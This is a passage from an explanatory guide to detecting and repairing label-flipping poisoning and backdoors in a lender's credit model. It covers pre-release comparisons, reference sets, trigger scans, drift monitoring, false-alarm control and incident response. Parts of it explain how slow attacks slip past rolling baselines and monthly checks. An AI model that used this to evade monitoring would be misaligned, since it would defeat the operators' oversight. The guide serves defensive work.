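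A lender cannot treat the 111 flips as a safe margin because, like the upper bound, the figure assumes a model that fits every changed label, which ordinary training does not require. The method is more useful for choosing which labels to check. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the method can list training labels that could have led to it, and the lender can compare those labels with bank records.

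### Combining the checks

Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that many filters have been defeated by attacks adapted to them. A filter's success against last year's attack is therefore weak evidence that it will stop the next one, and an operator should not rely on any single filter. Checks that use different information work better together, because an attacker who disguises a record's values to pass two outlier filters still has to get past a limit on each clerk's changes and a comparison with bank records. The lender should start with the limit within groups and the relabelling of small samples, because they can expose 101 flipped labels that look ordinary in every other respect.

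## Comparing a retrained model with the old one before release

Before releasing a retrained model, the operator can run it and the version in use on the same cases to see which decisions would change. False labels that get past every filter help the attacker only if they change some decisions, so the operator can look for their effects among these differences. The comparison needs no labels, so false labels cannot distort it. However, it doesn't show which version is right. To judge that, the operator needs a reference set, which is a protected collection of cases with known correct answers.

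For the lender, the release procedure has five steps:

1. Run both versions on last month's applications, using only the data the lender had on the day of each decision.
2. List every application on which the versions disagree, with both scores. Count new approvals and new refusals separately, because they can cancel out in the overall approval rate.
3. Break the list down by group, such as type of employment or region, and by source, such as each broker.
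4. Test both versions on the reference set, one group at a time.
5. Have a named person who did not train the model accept or refuse the new version and record the reason.

If the team has also changed the training code, it should use the new code to train a model on the old data too. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the code or the data changed the decisions.

Bursztein advises operators of abuse filters to compare each new classifier with the previous one, and to release it only if it gives accurate results on a "golden dataset" of normal content and known attacks. He gives no figures on how many attacks these checks have stopped.

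### Sixty changed decisions

Suppose the employee at the servicing firm has flipped 101 labels and the lender retrains the model. The model also uses income and debt, so the new version approves only the stronger applicants among the newly self-employed. When the lender runs last month's 10,000 applications through the new version, 60 decisions (0.6%) change, all from refusal to approval. A manager who saw only that percentage would probably release the new version.

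| Applications | Number | Changed decisions | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| From the online form | 7,000 | 42 | 0.6% |
| From brokers | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Newly self-employed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 0 | 0% |

The breakdown by source looks normal because the newly self-employed apply through both channels. This breakdown would be more useful if a broker had poisoned the data to get its own clients accepted. The breakdown by group shows that the new version reverses 60% of the decisions about the newly self-employed, who make up 1% of applicants.

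If the 60 changes were spread evenly over all applicants, a group of 100 would contain an average of 0.6 changes, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 2,500. The lender could check 500 groups of this size and expect fewer than one false alarm. It should check that many, covering every field and the common pairs of fields, because it does not know which group an attacker would target.

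### How many decisions honest retraining changes

In practice, changes in decisions are not spread evenly, and retraining causes many of them even without poisoning. Two versions of a model can disagree on many cases even if they are almost equally accurate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the second model corrects some of the first model's mistakes and makes no new ones, they disagree on 1% of cases. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 19%.

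Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured these disagreements for a neural network on census, credit and mortgage data. To imitate a small update, they trained one version on a random 95% of the data and the next on all of it. To imitate a large update, they trained the first version on only half the data. They also trained several versions on the same data with different random starts and counted the cases on which any two versions disagreed.

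| Data | Small update | Large update | Same data, different random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Credit | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Mortgages | 0.7% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between versions. The lender's 0.6% is below every figure in the table, so a limit on the total number of changed decisions would not have stopped the release. The share of decisions that normally change also depends on the model. A second network, designed to provide uncertainty estimates, changed between 6.7% and 12% of decisions after the large update. In both kinds of update, the added records came from the same collection as the old ones. A lender's newer records may describe different applicants and economic conditions, so retraining without poisoned data could change more decisions than these experiments suggest.

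Retrained models disagree more often when datasets are small. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) retrained classifiers on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. The accuracy of two retrained versions differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. These figures don't show how often two versions of a loan model would normally disagree, because the data describe molecules and materials and any two resamples shared only about 40% of the original examples. Averaging five models, each trained on its own resample, cut the disagreements by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, and this remedy may carry over better to loan models. Fewer ordinary changes would make unusual ones easier for an operator to spot, although an average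 of five models can still learn a false pattern that is present in all five resamples.

The lender should measure how many decisions normally change when it refits its own model. It can refit the current version 20 times, each time on a random 95% of the old data, replay the same applications, and count the changed decisions in each group. If retraining has introduced nothing unusual, the new version's count for a given group will exceed the highest of the 20 counts only about 5% of the time. With hundreds of groups, that would still produce many false alarms, so the lender should start with the groups that exceed their normal counts by the widest margin.

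The scores help to sort the list further. In simulated data, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that predictions varied most between retrainings for people at intermediate risk. A small change in score can change a decision only if the score was already close to the threshold. For the lender, a fall from 10.2% to 9.8% is ordinary, but a fall from 20% to 9.9% needs an explanation. Refitting the model on the same data with different random starts also helps. In experiments by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, the cases that changed with the random start included 73% to 85% of those that changed after a small update. A decision that changed in the new model but stayed the same in every refit therefore deserves a closer look.

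Even without an attack, the decisions for a whole group can change between versions. If the model makes a single estimate for a group whose true default risk is exactly at the 10% limit, chance alone will put that estimate above the limit in some versions and below it in others. A large change in one group is therefore a reason to check verified outcomes, but it is not proof of poisoning by itself.

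*PDx* (2025), a study of models for digital lending, found that the version in its twelfth month caught an additional 2.2% of defaulters on peer-to-peer loans. A lender that refused all changes would lose this improvement.

### Comparing with older versions

The employee who flips only ten labels a month lowers the group's predicted risk by one point each time. If the model makes a single estimate for the group, comparing its decisions with those of any earlier version shows no change for ten months. The lender therefore has to compare average scores in each group as well as decisions.

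Chance limits how small a shift the lender can recognise. For two independent samples of 1,000 borrowers with a true default risk of 20%, the standard deviation of the difference between their default rates is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A shift of one point from one month to the next could easily be chance. Measured against a fixed version from before the first flip, the shift reaches four points in the fourth month. That is more than twice the standard deviation, and it comes seven months before the lender would start accepting the group. Versions that share most of their training records vary less by chance, so the lender can often set a tighter limit.

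The lender should compare each new version with the last several, to see when a shift began, and with one fixed early version, to see how far it has gone. The early version should be one whose training data somebody has audited. This baseline will become outdated as applicants and the economy change. Before the lender replaces it, a named person should check the accumulated difference between the baseline and the current model against verified outcomes. If the lender moved the baseline forward every few months without this check, a slow attack could again go undetected.

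### How many cases a reference set needs

Suppose the lender draws 300 past cases at random for its reference set. The set has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one newly self-employed borrower, but it will contain only about three on average. If three such borrowers each have a true default risk of 20%, all three will repay about half the time, so the lender cannot tell from their outcomes whether 20% or 10% is the better estimate.

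For a loan, the known answer is whether the borrower repaid, but a single repaid loan does not prove that approving it was right, so the lender has to compare a group's average predicted risk with its verified default rate. Suppose the reference set holds 100 newly self-employed borrowers, and the lender rejects any model version that predicts an average risk of about 10% for them if 16 or more defaulted. If the true risk were 10%, the lender would wrongly reject the version about 4% of the time. If the true risk were 20%, the lender would catch the error about 87% of the time. With 200 borrowers and a cut-off of 28 defaults, the lender would catch it about 99% of the time, with a similar false alarm rate.

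The lender would need about 10,000 verified cases to get 100 newly self-employed borrowers by random drawing. If it draws 100 from each of 20 separate groups, it needs only 2,000 cases in total. It should then report results for each group separately, or weight the groups by their share of applicants, because the set no longer resembles the population. The final size depends on the smallest differences that matter. Telling a 12% risk from a 10% risk takes far more than 100 cases.

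### Protecting and updating the reference set

Like a test set split off from the training data, a reference set can't reveal poisoned labels if its own labels come from the same source as the training labels. Suppose the lender takes the outcomes for its 100 newly self-employed borrowers from the servicing firm's file. About half of the 20 defaults would then be labeled "repaid", leaving about ten recorded defaults. The poisoned version's predicted default rate of 9.9% would almost exactly match the reference set, and the old version's correct prediction of 20% would look like an error.

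Someone outside the servicing firm should therefore determine the outcomes from bank records. The lender should store the reference set outside the training system and give write access only to people who neither supply training data nor train models. The training team should see the results for each group but not the individual cases. A team that can see the cases, or test as often as it likes, may end up adjusting the model until it passes, and the results would then overstate how well the model works on new applicants. The training program should exclude every reference case, including copies that arrive later in another file.

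The test set has to change as applicants change, and an attacker could use an update to bring in the same false pattern. The lender can reduce this risk by adding new cases as a separate block, keeping the old blocks, and testing every version of the model on each block. If a version does well on the new block and badly on the old ones, either the applicants have changed or someone has tampered with the new block. Rechecking the outcomes in the new block can help to tell which. The lender should retire old cases by age, never because the latest model gets them wrong.

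The model's decisions should not determine which new cases are added either. If the lender adds only applicants whom the current version accepted, the set will gradually lose the people it refuses. To get outcomes for them, the lender could grant loans to a small random sample of those refused. If a default again costs nine times as much as a lost customer, lending to 100 newly self-employed applicants costs more than refusing them, by the equivalent of 100 lost customers. If that is too expensive, the lender has to rely on old outcomes and should record how old they are.

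### Running the new version on live cases

After the replay, the operator can run the new version in parallel with the old one. Both score each live case, but only the old version's result is used, and the operator logs both. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. It can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as a broker's new form that leaves a field empty. It also covers applicants who arrived after the lender had prepared the replay data. In one week, the lender would receive about 25 applications from the newly self-employed, and the two versions would give different results for about 15 of them.

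A parallel run shows disagreements immediately, but it cannot show which version is right until the loans have had time to default. The lender never learns whether applicants refused by the old version would have repaid, so it still needs the reference set however long the run lasts.

Bursztein also lists A/B testing, in which the new version decides a fraction of the cases. This suits a spam filter better than a lender, because a user can retrieve a wrongly blocked message from the spam folder, but a loan is hard to take back. A/B testing is also a weaker test for small groups than a parallel run, in which both versions judge the same people. If the new version decides 5% of a month's applications, only about five will come from the newly self-employed, and the lender has to compare them with other applicants the old version judged.

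### Why a backdoor can pass

These comparisons can reveal a backdoor only if some of the cases contain its trigger. If one honest application in a million contains the trigger, a replay of 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including it. A larger reference set hardly helps, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in honest applications.

A backdoor scanner generates possible triggers itself, typically by searching for a small change to the input, such as a patch on an image, that pushes many different cases towards the same decision. The lender can search its application fields in a similar way by taking 200 refused applications, replacing one entry at a time with every value that occurs in the training data, and listing the replacements that turn most refusals into approvals. With 30 fields of 50 values each, this means calculating 300,000 scores, which an ordinary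 computer can do quickly for a small model. For fields with a limited number of values, the search can be complete, because the model can only have learned a trigger that was in its training data.

The search grows quickly if the trigger combines several entries. Testing every pair of entries would take about 218 million scores, and testing every set of three would take about 100 billion. Free-text fields and language models allow far more combinations than anyone could test, so people who build scanners for them have to guess what form a trigger might take. A clean scan therefore rules out only the kinds of trigger that the scanner searched for.

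A positive result doesn't prove poisoning either, because the scan would also flag correct exceptions, such as the one for the small employer whose staff always repaid. The lender should compare the result with the same scan of the old version, then look up the training records behind any new exception and check their outcomes.

### Rules for banks and medical devices

US bank supervisors do not ask banks to compare a retrained model with the old one, list changed decisions or run both versions in parallel. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026, states that validation generally takes place before a model's first use. After that, its timing and extent depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent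 experts with enough standing to get changes made. Whoever accepts or refuses a new version should be such an expert.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to conventional AI, such as the lender's model, but excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that judges applications.

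The Federal Reserve has withdrawn the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, so an audit checklist based on it is out of date. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on how banks use AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more specific advice on medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include:

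- tests of each new version against both the original device and the last modified version
- criteria for acceptance, set in advance
- representative test data, kept separate from the training data, and measures to stop developers from gaining access to it
- controls against malicious additions to the data or deletions from it
- a commitment to record any failed test that the company cannot resolve, and not to release the change

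The first item guards against small changes that add up, and the last bars managers from releasing a version that has failed. The guidance also recommends that companies assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes.

These recommendations come from the December 2024 edition. Manufacturers should work from the current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August 2025. It still recommends that a plan cover the changes, the methods for testing them and their likely impact. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device generally requires a supplementary application unless it is consistent with such a plan and the device remains safe and effective.

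*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers do not use these plans, citing a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*.

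## Monitoring decisions in use

A retrained model can pass every comparison before release and still make wrong decisions afterwards. A replay of last month's cases can miss a backdoor, because the first application that carries its trigger may arrive months later. Some models also keep learning between releases. The operator therefore has to monitor the model's decisions in use and record each one.

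### What to record

| Record for each decision | What the lender can do with it |
|---|---|
| Case number, time, and broker or online form | Count decisions by month and source |
| Every input, exactly as the model received it | Score the case again with any version |
| Score, threshold and decision | Tell a changed score from a changed threshold |
| Model version | Find every decision a faulty version made |
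| Human override, with the employee and the reason | See where staff disagree with the model |
| Appeal and its result | Find applicants the model wrongly refused |
| Outcome, its date and who reported it | Compare predicted with actual defaults |

The lender has to store the inputs each decision used, because the credit bureau may later correct its file, and a fresh download would then produce a different score. It should also log fields the model doesn't use, such as region, so it can break the decisions down by group. Like a label history, the log should go in a ledger that people can only add to.

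The lender can use this log to track approval rates, the distribution of scores, overrides, appeals, and errors once outcomes are known. Appeals can reveal only wrong refusals, because approved applicants have no reason to appeal. Sixty wrong approvals a month would therefore produce no appeals. Overrides can reveal both kinds of error if staff review approvals as well as refusals. A fall in overrides may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking.

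The lender should also send a set of fixed, fictional applications with known answers through the live system every day. Between releases, a model with fixed parameters should give each of them the same score. If a score changes, someone has changed the model file or the program that prepares the inputs. If only the decision changes, someone has moved the threshold. In a model that learns continuously, a gradual change in these scores shows that the decision criterion is shifting. For a judge model, whose scores vary between runs, the exam board has to compare averages. The lender must keep the fictional applications out of its training data and approval statistics. It should also keep them secret, because an attacker who knew them could avoid changing those decisions.

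### Why normal inputs prove little

Many operators watch only the inputs, because inputs are available immediately. Researchers distinguish two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the distribution of the inputs changes, for example because more young people apply. In real drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so that the same kind of applicant defaults more often than before. Label flipping imitates real drift without changing any inputs, so any measure calculated from the inputs is the same before and after the attack.

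In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) confirmed that monitors that don't use labels can miss label poisoning. He used 1.37 million loans that the American platform Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and monitored its inputs, its scores and two measures of its confidence in later years. He then flipped default labels, starting with 3% in 2009 and rising to 25% from 2013 onwards. None of the measures changed, which he points out follows from the design because none of the monitors use the labels.

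But Solozobov never retrained the model. Once an operator retrains on false labels, the same applicants get different scores. The lender's newly self-employed applicants have the same incomes and debts as last year, but the model's average predicted risk for them has fallen from 20% to 9.9%. The operator can therefore detect poisoned labels after retraining by monitoring score distributions and approval rates, but not by monitoring inputs. If a group's scores move while its inputs stay the same, the cause is probably the model or its training data.

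Errors calculated from reported outcomes are not a safe check either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on monitoring risk decisions, notes that poisoning makes outcome-based detectors unreliable when labels arrive late. The clerk who falsified old outcomes may also report the new ones, so the lender should calculate errors from bank records for at least a sample of loans, as it does for the reference set.

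### Three measures of change

After the lender releases the poisoned version, the model approves 80 of the 100 newly self-employed applicants each month instead of 20. Total approvals rise from 6,000 to 6,060 out of 10,000, or from 60.0% to 60.6%.

A significance test compares such a change with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is this month's approval rate, p₀ is the baseline rate, and n is the number of decisions this month. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. For all applications it is 0.49 percentage points, so the rise of 0.6 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, in about 22% of months. For the newly self-employed, the standard error is 4 points and the rise is 15 standard errors.

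The formula treats the baseline rate as exactly known. If the lender estimates it from a single earlier month, that estimate also varies by chance, and the overall rise is only about 0.9 standard errors. Using a full year of decisions for the baseline largely avoids this problem.

Credit risk departments often use the population stability index (PSI) instead:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

The lender sorts its cases into categories, such as "approved" and "refused" or ten bands of scores. The population stability index compares each category's share of cases in the baseline with its share now. By the customary rule, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) also suggests a measure that is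 easier to explain, the overlap between the old and new distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each category.

| Measure | All applications | Newly self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate before and after | 60.0%, 60.6% | 20%, 80% |
| Change in standard errors | 1.2 | 15 |
| PSI | 0.00015 | 1.66 |
| Overlap | 99.4% | 40% |

A lender that watches only the overall rate will see nothing unusual on any of these measures. The overall rate would have to rise to about 75% before its population stability index (PSI) reached 0.1, and opposite changes in two groups would cancel out in the overall rate.

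The usual PSI alarm levels do not depend on the number of cases, which du Pisanie and colleagues consider a serious weakness. If the lender sorts a group's 100 monthly applications into ten equal bands of scores, chance alone will push the PSI above 0.1 in about a third of months. With 10,000 applications, this almost never happens. The index can also miss a real change near the alarm level. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), they simulated a shift corresponding to a PSI of about 0.25, and the calculated index fell below 0.25 in 27.5% of the samples. If a category is empty in one of the two periods, the index becomes infinite, so the lender has to merge sparse categories first.

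Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since in large samples they flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, usually strong evidence of change, but hardly any lender would need to act on it. An alarm should therefore require a change that is both statistically significant and above a minimum size, such as five percentage points in a group's approval rate.

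The third measure, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), adds up deviations over time. The statistician Ewan Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. To detect a rise, the lender calculates each month

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The sum starts at zero, and zₜ is the month's deviation from the baseline in standard errors. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps small chance deviations from adding up. A second sum with the sign of zₜ reversed detects a fall.

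The cumulative sum test is most useful for small, lasting changes. Suppose a group's approval rate rises from 20% to 24% and stays there, a change of one standard error for 100 applications. A monthly test that requires three standard errors would take 44 months on average to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum test, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, would take about eight.

### A slow rise

Suppose the attacker instead moves the group's approval rate by two points a month. The table leaves out chance variation and uses a standard error of 4 points throughout.

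| Month | Approval rate | Standard errors above previous month | Standard errors above fixed 20% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

A lender that compares each month with the one before never sees a rise of more than half a standard error. Measured against the fixed baseline, the rise reaches three standard errors after six months. The cumulative sum passes 4 in the fifth month only because it also uses the fixed baseline. If the lender calculated it from monthly changes instead, it would stay at zero, because each change would add 0.5 and the allowance would subtract 0.5.

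Many monitoring programs update their baseline automatically, for example by using the average of the last six months. The baseline then includes the shift the attacker has already caused. If the approval rate rises by two points a month, the six-month average is at most seven points, or 1.75 standard errors, below the current rate. The approval rate could climb from 20% to 80% over 30 months without that gap reaching two standard errors.

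The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. In the unaltered Lending Club data, the PSI of the scores against the 2008 baseline was 0.24 in 2011 and 0.49 in 2012, and it stayed above 0.6 from then on. The scores shifted because the borrowers and the lending standards had changed. If such shifts keep the alarm on all the time, it can't warn the lender of an attack. The lender should therefore replace its baseline from time to time, after the same check it applies to the fixed early version it uses before a release.

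### Five false alarms a month

The lender has to check many groups, as it does before a release. If it tests 500 groups a month and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will get about five false alarms each month. Someone has to read the changed decisions behind each alarm and check outcomes. If nearly every alarm is false, the staff will soon stop taking them seriously.

Repeated testing adds to the problem: a single group tested every month at the 1% level has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm within five years. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?*, a preprint on drift detection, that ordinary tests lose their validity when an operator repeats them continuously. A cumulative sum accounts for repetition through the choice of its alarm threshold, h. With h = 4, it gives a false alarm for one group about once in 28 years, if chance deviations follow a normal distribution. Across 500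 groups, it still gives about 1.5 false alarms a month.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 1% chance of any false alarm in a month, each of the 500 groups gets a rate of 0.002%. These stricter limits make slow attacks harder to catch, so the lender may prefer to allot more of the 1% to the groups where an attack is most likely or would do most harm. The next table compares these rules for the rise of two points a month.

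| Rule | False alarms a month | Standard errors needed | Month in which the slow rise reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 groups at 1% | 5 | 2.6 | 6 |
| All 500 groups at 0.002% | 0.01 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 20 priority groups at 1% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 6 |
| The other 480 groups at 0.1% | 0.5 | 3.3 | 7 |

With the mixed rule in the last two rows, the lender gets about two false alarms every three months and loses at most a month in detecting a slow attack. All these rules would catch the sudden rise of 15 standard errors immediately.

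The lender can choose its 20 priority groups by how much a wrong decision costs and how many people it would affect. It should also favour groups with few training records, groups whose average predicted risk is close to the 10% limit, and groups whose labels come from a handful of employees, because an attacker needs fewer false labels or help from fewer employees to change decisions there. The newly self-employed would meet several of these criteria. The lender should choose the groups before looking at the month's results, because picking the most striking groups afterwards brings back the problem of many tests.

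Another correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The lender sorts the p-values of its m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

pᵢ ≤ i × q/m

It then investigates the group at that rank and every group with a smaller p-value. With 500 groups and q = 10%, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0002 if it is the only one to qualify, but the tenth smallest only has to be below 0.002. If the tests are independent, at most a tenth of the alarms will be false on average. This suits a lender that expects several real changes at once, for instance after a new product or a change in interest rates. Most of those changes will have legitimate causes, and the procedure cannot separate them from poisoning.

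### Outcomes that arrive late

According to Solozobov, labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. If the lender's labels take 12 months, it will have approved about 960 newly self-employed applicants before it knows how many of the first month's 80 defaulted. The old version would have refused 720 of those 960.

Once the outcomes arrive, a single month's loans can be enough to reveal the error. Suppose the poisoned version predicts an average risk of 8% for the 80 people it approves each month, but their true average risk is 18%. The lender would expect six or seven defaults and see about 14, a difference of more than three standard errors.

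Early arrears can alert a lender to a problem before defaults do. The lender can compare the share of loans that are one payment behind after three months with the share in older groups of loans at the same age. Some borrowers who miss a payment catch up later, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not a measure of defaults. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) apply statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the cumulative sum, to models whose true labels are not yet available. They report that their method detects drift more often than earlier ones under the same limits on computing.

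### Outcomes that never arrive

The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If false "defaulted" labels lower a reliable group's approval rate, the lender can see the drop but cannot tell from its own loans whether it is justified.

Loans to a small random sample of refused applicants, already suggested for the reference set, can help here too. A program should pick the applicants, not loan officers, because loan officers would pick those who look most promising. The log should mark each of these loans as an exception and record its probability of selection.

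Suppose a group of 100 applicants a month has a true default risk of 5%, but the poisoned model predicts 12% and rejects them all. If the lender approves 10% of them as exceptions, it makes 120 such loans in a year. It can expect six defaults if the true risk is 5% and about 14 if it is 12%, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. If it approved only 2%, it would make 24 loans, too few to tell the two risks apart. The last of these loans also need another year to mature, so this method can't detect recent errors.

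When the lender estimates the default rate of all applicants, it has to weight each exception by the number of refused applicants it represents. If the program picks one in ten refused applicants, each exception counts ten times. Without these weights, the estimate would depend mostly on the applicants the model approves.

The cost of an exception depends on the applicant's true risk. With the same costs as before, an exception loses one unit on average at a risk of 20%, but only a tenth of a unit at 11%. If the refusal was wrong, the exception makes money, about half a unit on average at a risk of 5%. The lender can therefore sample more heavily just above its risk limit. But it should give every refused applicant it may lawfully lend to some chance of selection, since false labels can push a group's predicted risk far above the limit. Small loans are better for exceptions because borrowers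 are also harmed if they take on debts they cannot repay.

### How well drift alarms perform in tests

Studies from 2026 have tested automatic drift detectors on many kinds of data, but none retrained a lending model on poisoned labels and then monitored its decisions. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 data streams, some artificial and others containing measurements of insects. The detectors tracked a model's errors, which assumes that correct labels arrive immediately. They generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

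The researchers also tested three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual changes and varied the model whose errors the detectors monitored. These are the results for a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree that learns continuously.

| Model | Detector | Changes missed | Average delay when detected | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 40% | 518 cases | 9,728 cases |
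| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 60% | 2,858 cases | 91,195 cases |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 70% | 2,689 cases | 238,456 cases |
| Decision tree | ADWIN | 20% | 603 cases | 6,846 cases |
| Decision tree | CUSUM | 40% | 975 cases | 70,801 cases |
| Decision tree | DDM | 40% | 711 cases | 1,408 cases |

ADWIN compares newer errors with older ones over a window of adjustable length, and DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level. Even the shortest detection delay, 518 cases, would amount to five months of applications from the newly self-employed, plus the wait for outcomes. DDM's false alarms became about 170 times as frequent when the researchers switched to a different model, so a detector's performance with one model is a poor guide to its performance with another.

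Oda tested detectors mainly on artificial data streams, with a model that learned continuously. On a stream in which only the threshold between two classes moved, ADWIN missed the change in 60% of runs. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Oda's own detector, which monitors inputs and labels separately, missed no changes and gave no false alarms in 40 runs. With so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%, and nobody else has repeated the test. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, changes in the relationship between inputs and labels were detected 1,000 cases later.

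Two studies of security software examined deliberate changes. In one, Nwokoye and colleagues flipped labels in the training stream of a detector for attacks on internet-connected devices and checked whether drift alarms fell on poisoned records. None did, but this test is too strict, because a drift detector reacts to a run of errors and will rarely raise its alarm at the exact record that caused them. One model gave no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of labels were false, but by then its accuracy had fallen from 90% to 19%, which an operator would have noticed without the alarms.

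Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, paired a malware classifier with a drift detector that sent the 500 most unusual files to a human analyst. The attacker planted a backdoor using harmless, correctly labelled files, and then had to get malware past both the classifier and the detector. In one set of tests, the backdoor fooled the classifier alone 87% to 100% of the time. When the detector was also in use, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful, because a detector built on an autoencoder learned to place files carrying the backdoor's trigger further from ordinary ones. The protection depended on the detector's design, and the analyst had to inspect 8% to 12% of all files.

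*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually became wrong. The detectors missed drift below a certain speed, caught nearly all drift above it, and never detected a disturbance that swung evenly back and forth. The study did not involve poisoned training data, but one of its results is relevant to the lender's cumulative sum (CUSUM). On these signals, CUSUM gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because it assumes that ordinary variation stays the same over time. A lender whose approvals rise every December has to compare each December with earlier ones, or the sum will accumulate seasonal changes.

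In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then added a known change at a random point, such as swapped labels. Detectors performed clearly better with settings chosen on other datasets than with their default settings. A lender can test its own alarms in a similar way on a copy of its old decision log, but it should keep the log in its original order so that seasonal changes and drift not caused by poisoning remain. It can then raise the approval rate of randomly chosen groups by two percentage points a month, and count how many months pass before each alarm and how many alarms come from groups it had not changed.

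## Finding the cause and repairing the damage

When an alarm goes off for the newly self-employed, the lender knows that its decisions have changed but not why. The cause may be poisoning, drift, a fault in the software that prepares the data, or a new rule for labelling loans. The lender has to limit further harm before it knows the answer, and without destroying the evidence. A workable order is:

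1. Copy the access logs, decision log, label history, training snapshots, model file, threshold and program code to storage that nobody can overwrite. Access logs come first because many systems delete them automatically.
2. Stop retraining, and stop any automatic update of the monitoring baseline. Keep collecting new records, but hold them apart.
3. Fall back to a trusted version of the model or to human decisions.
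4. Test the rival explanations, working only on copies.

In the third step, the audited early version that the lender keeps as a fixed baseline is a safer choice than the previous version, which may also be poisoned. If a clerk has flipped ten labels a month for a year, last month's version is almost as wrong as this month's. If comparing the current model with the baseline shows that only one group's decisions have shifted, the lender can keep the current model for everyone else and give that group's 100 monthly applications to loan officers, who should not see the model's score because it could sway them.

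### Four explanations for one change

Suppose the group's predicted risk has fallen from 20% to 9.9%. Each explanation predicts something different about the records.

| Explanation | What the lender should find if it is true | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | False labels or inputs, concentrated in one group, source or period | Compare a sample of the group's labels with bank records, then trace the false ones through the label history |
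| Drift | Correct labels, and a real change in how often the group repays | Retrain on verified outcomes and see whether the shift remains |
| Pipeline fault | Correct supplier files but wrong values in the finished training table, starting with a software change | Compare the two row by row, and process the old files with both program versions |
| Changed labelling policy | Different labels for the same facts before and after a certain date, whichever clerk entered them | Label a sample of old loans under both rules |

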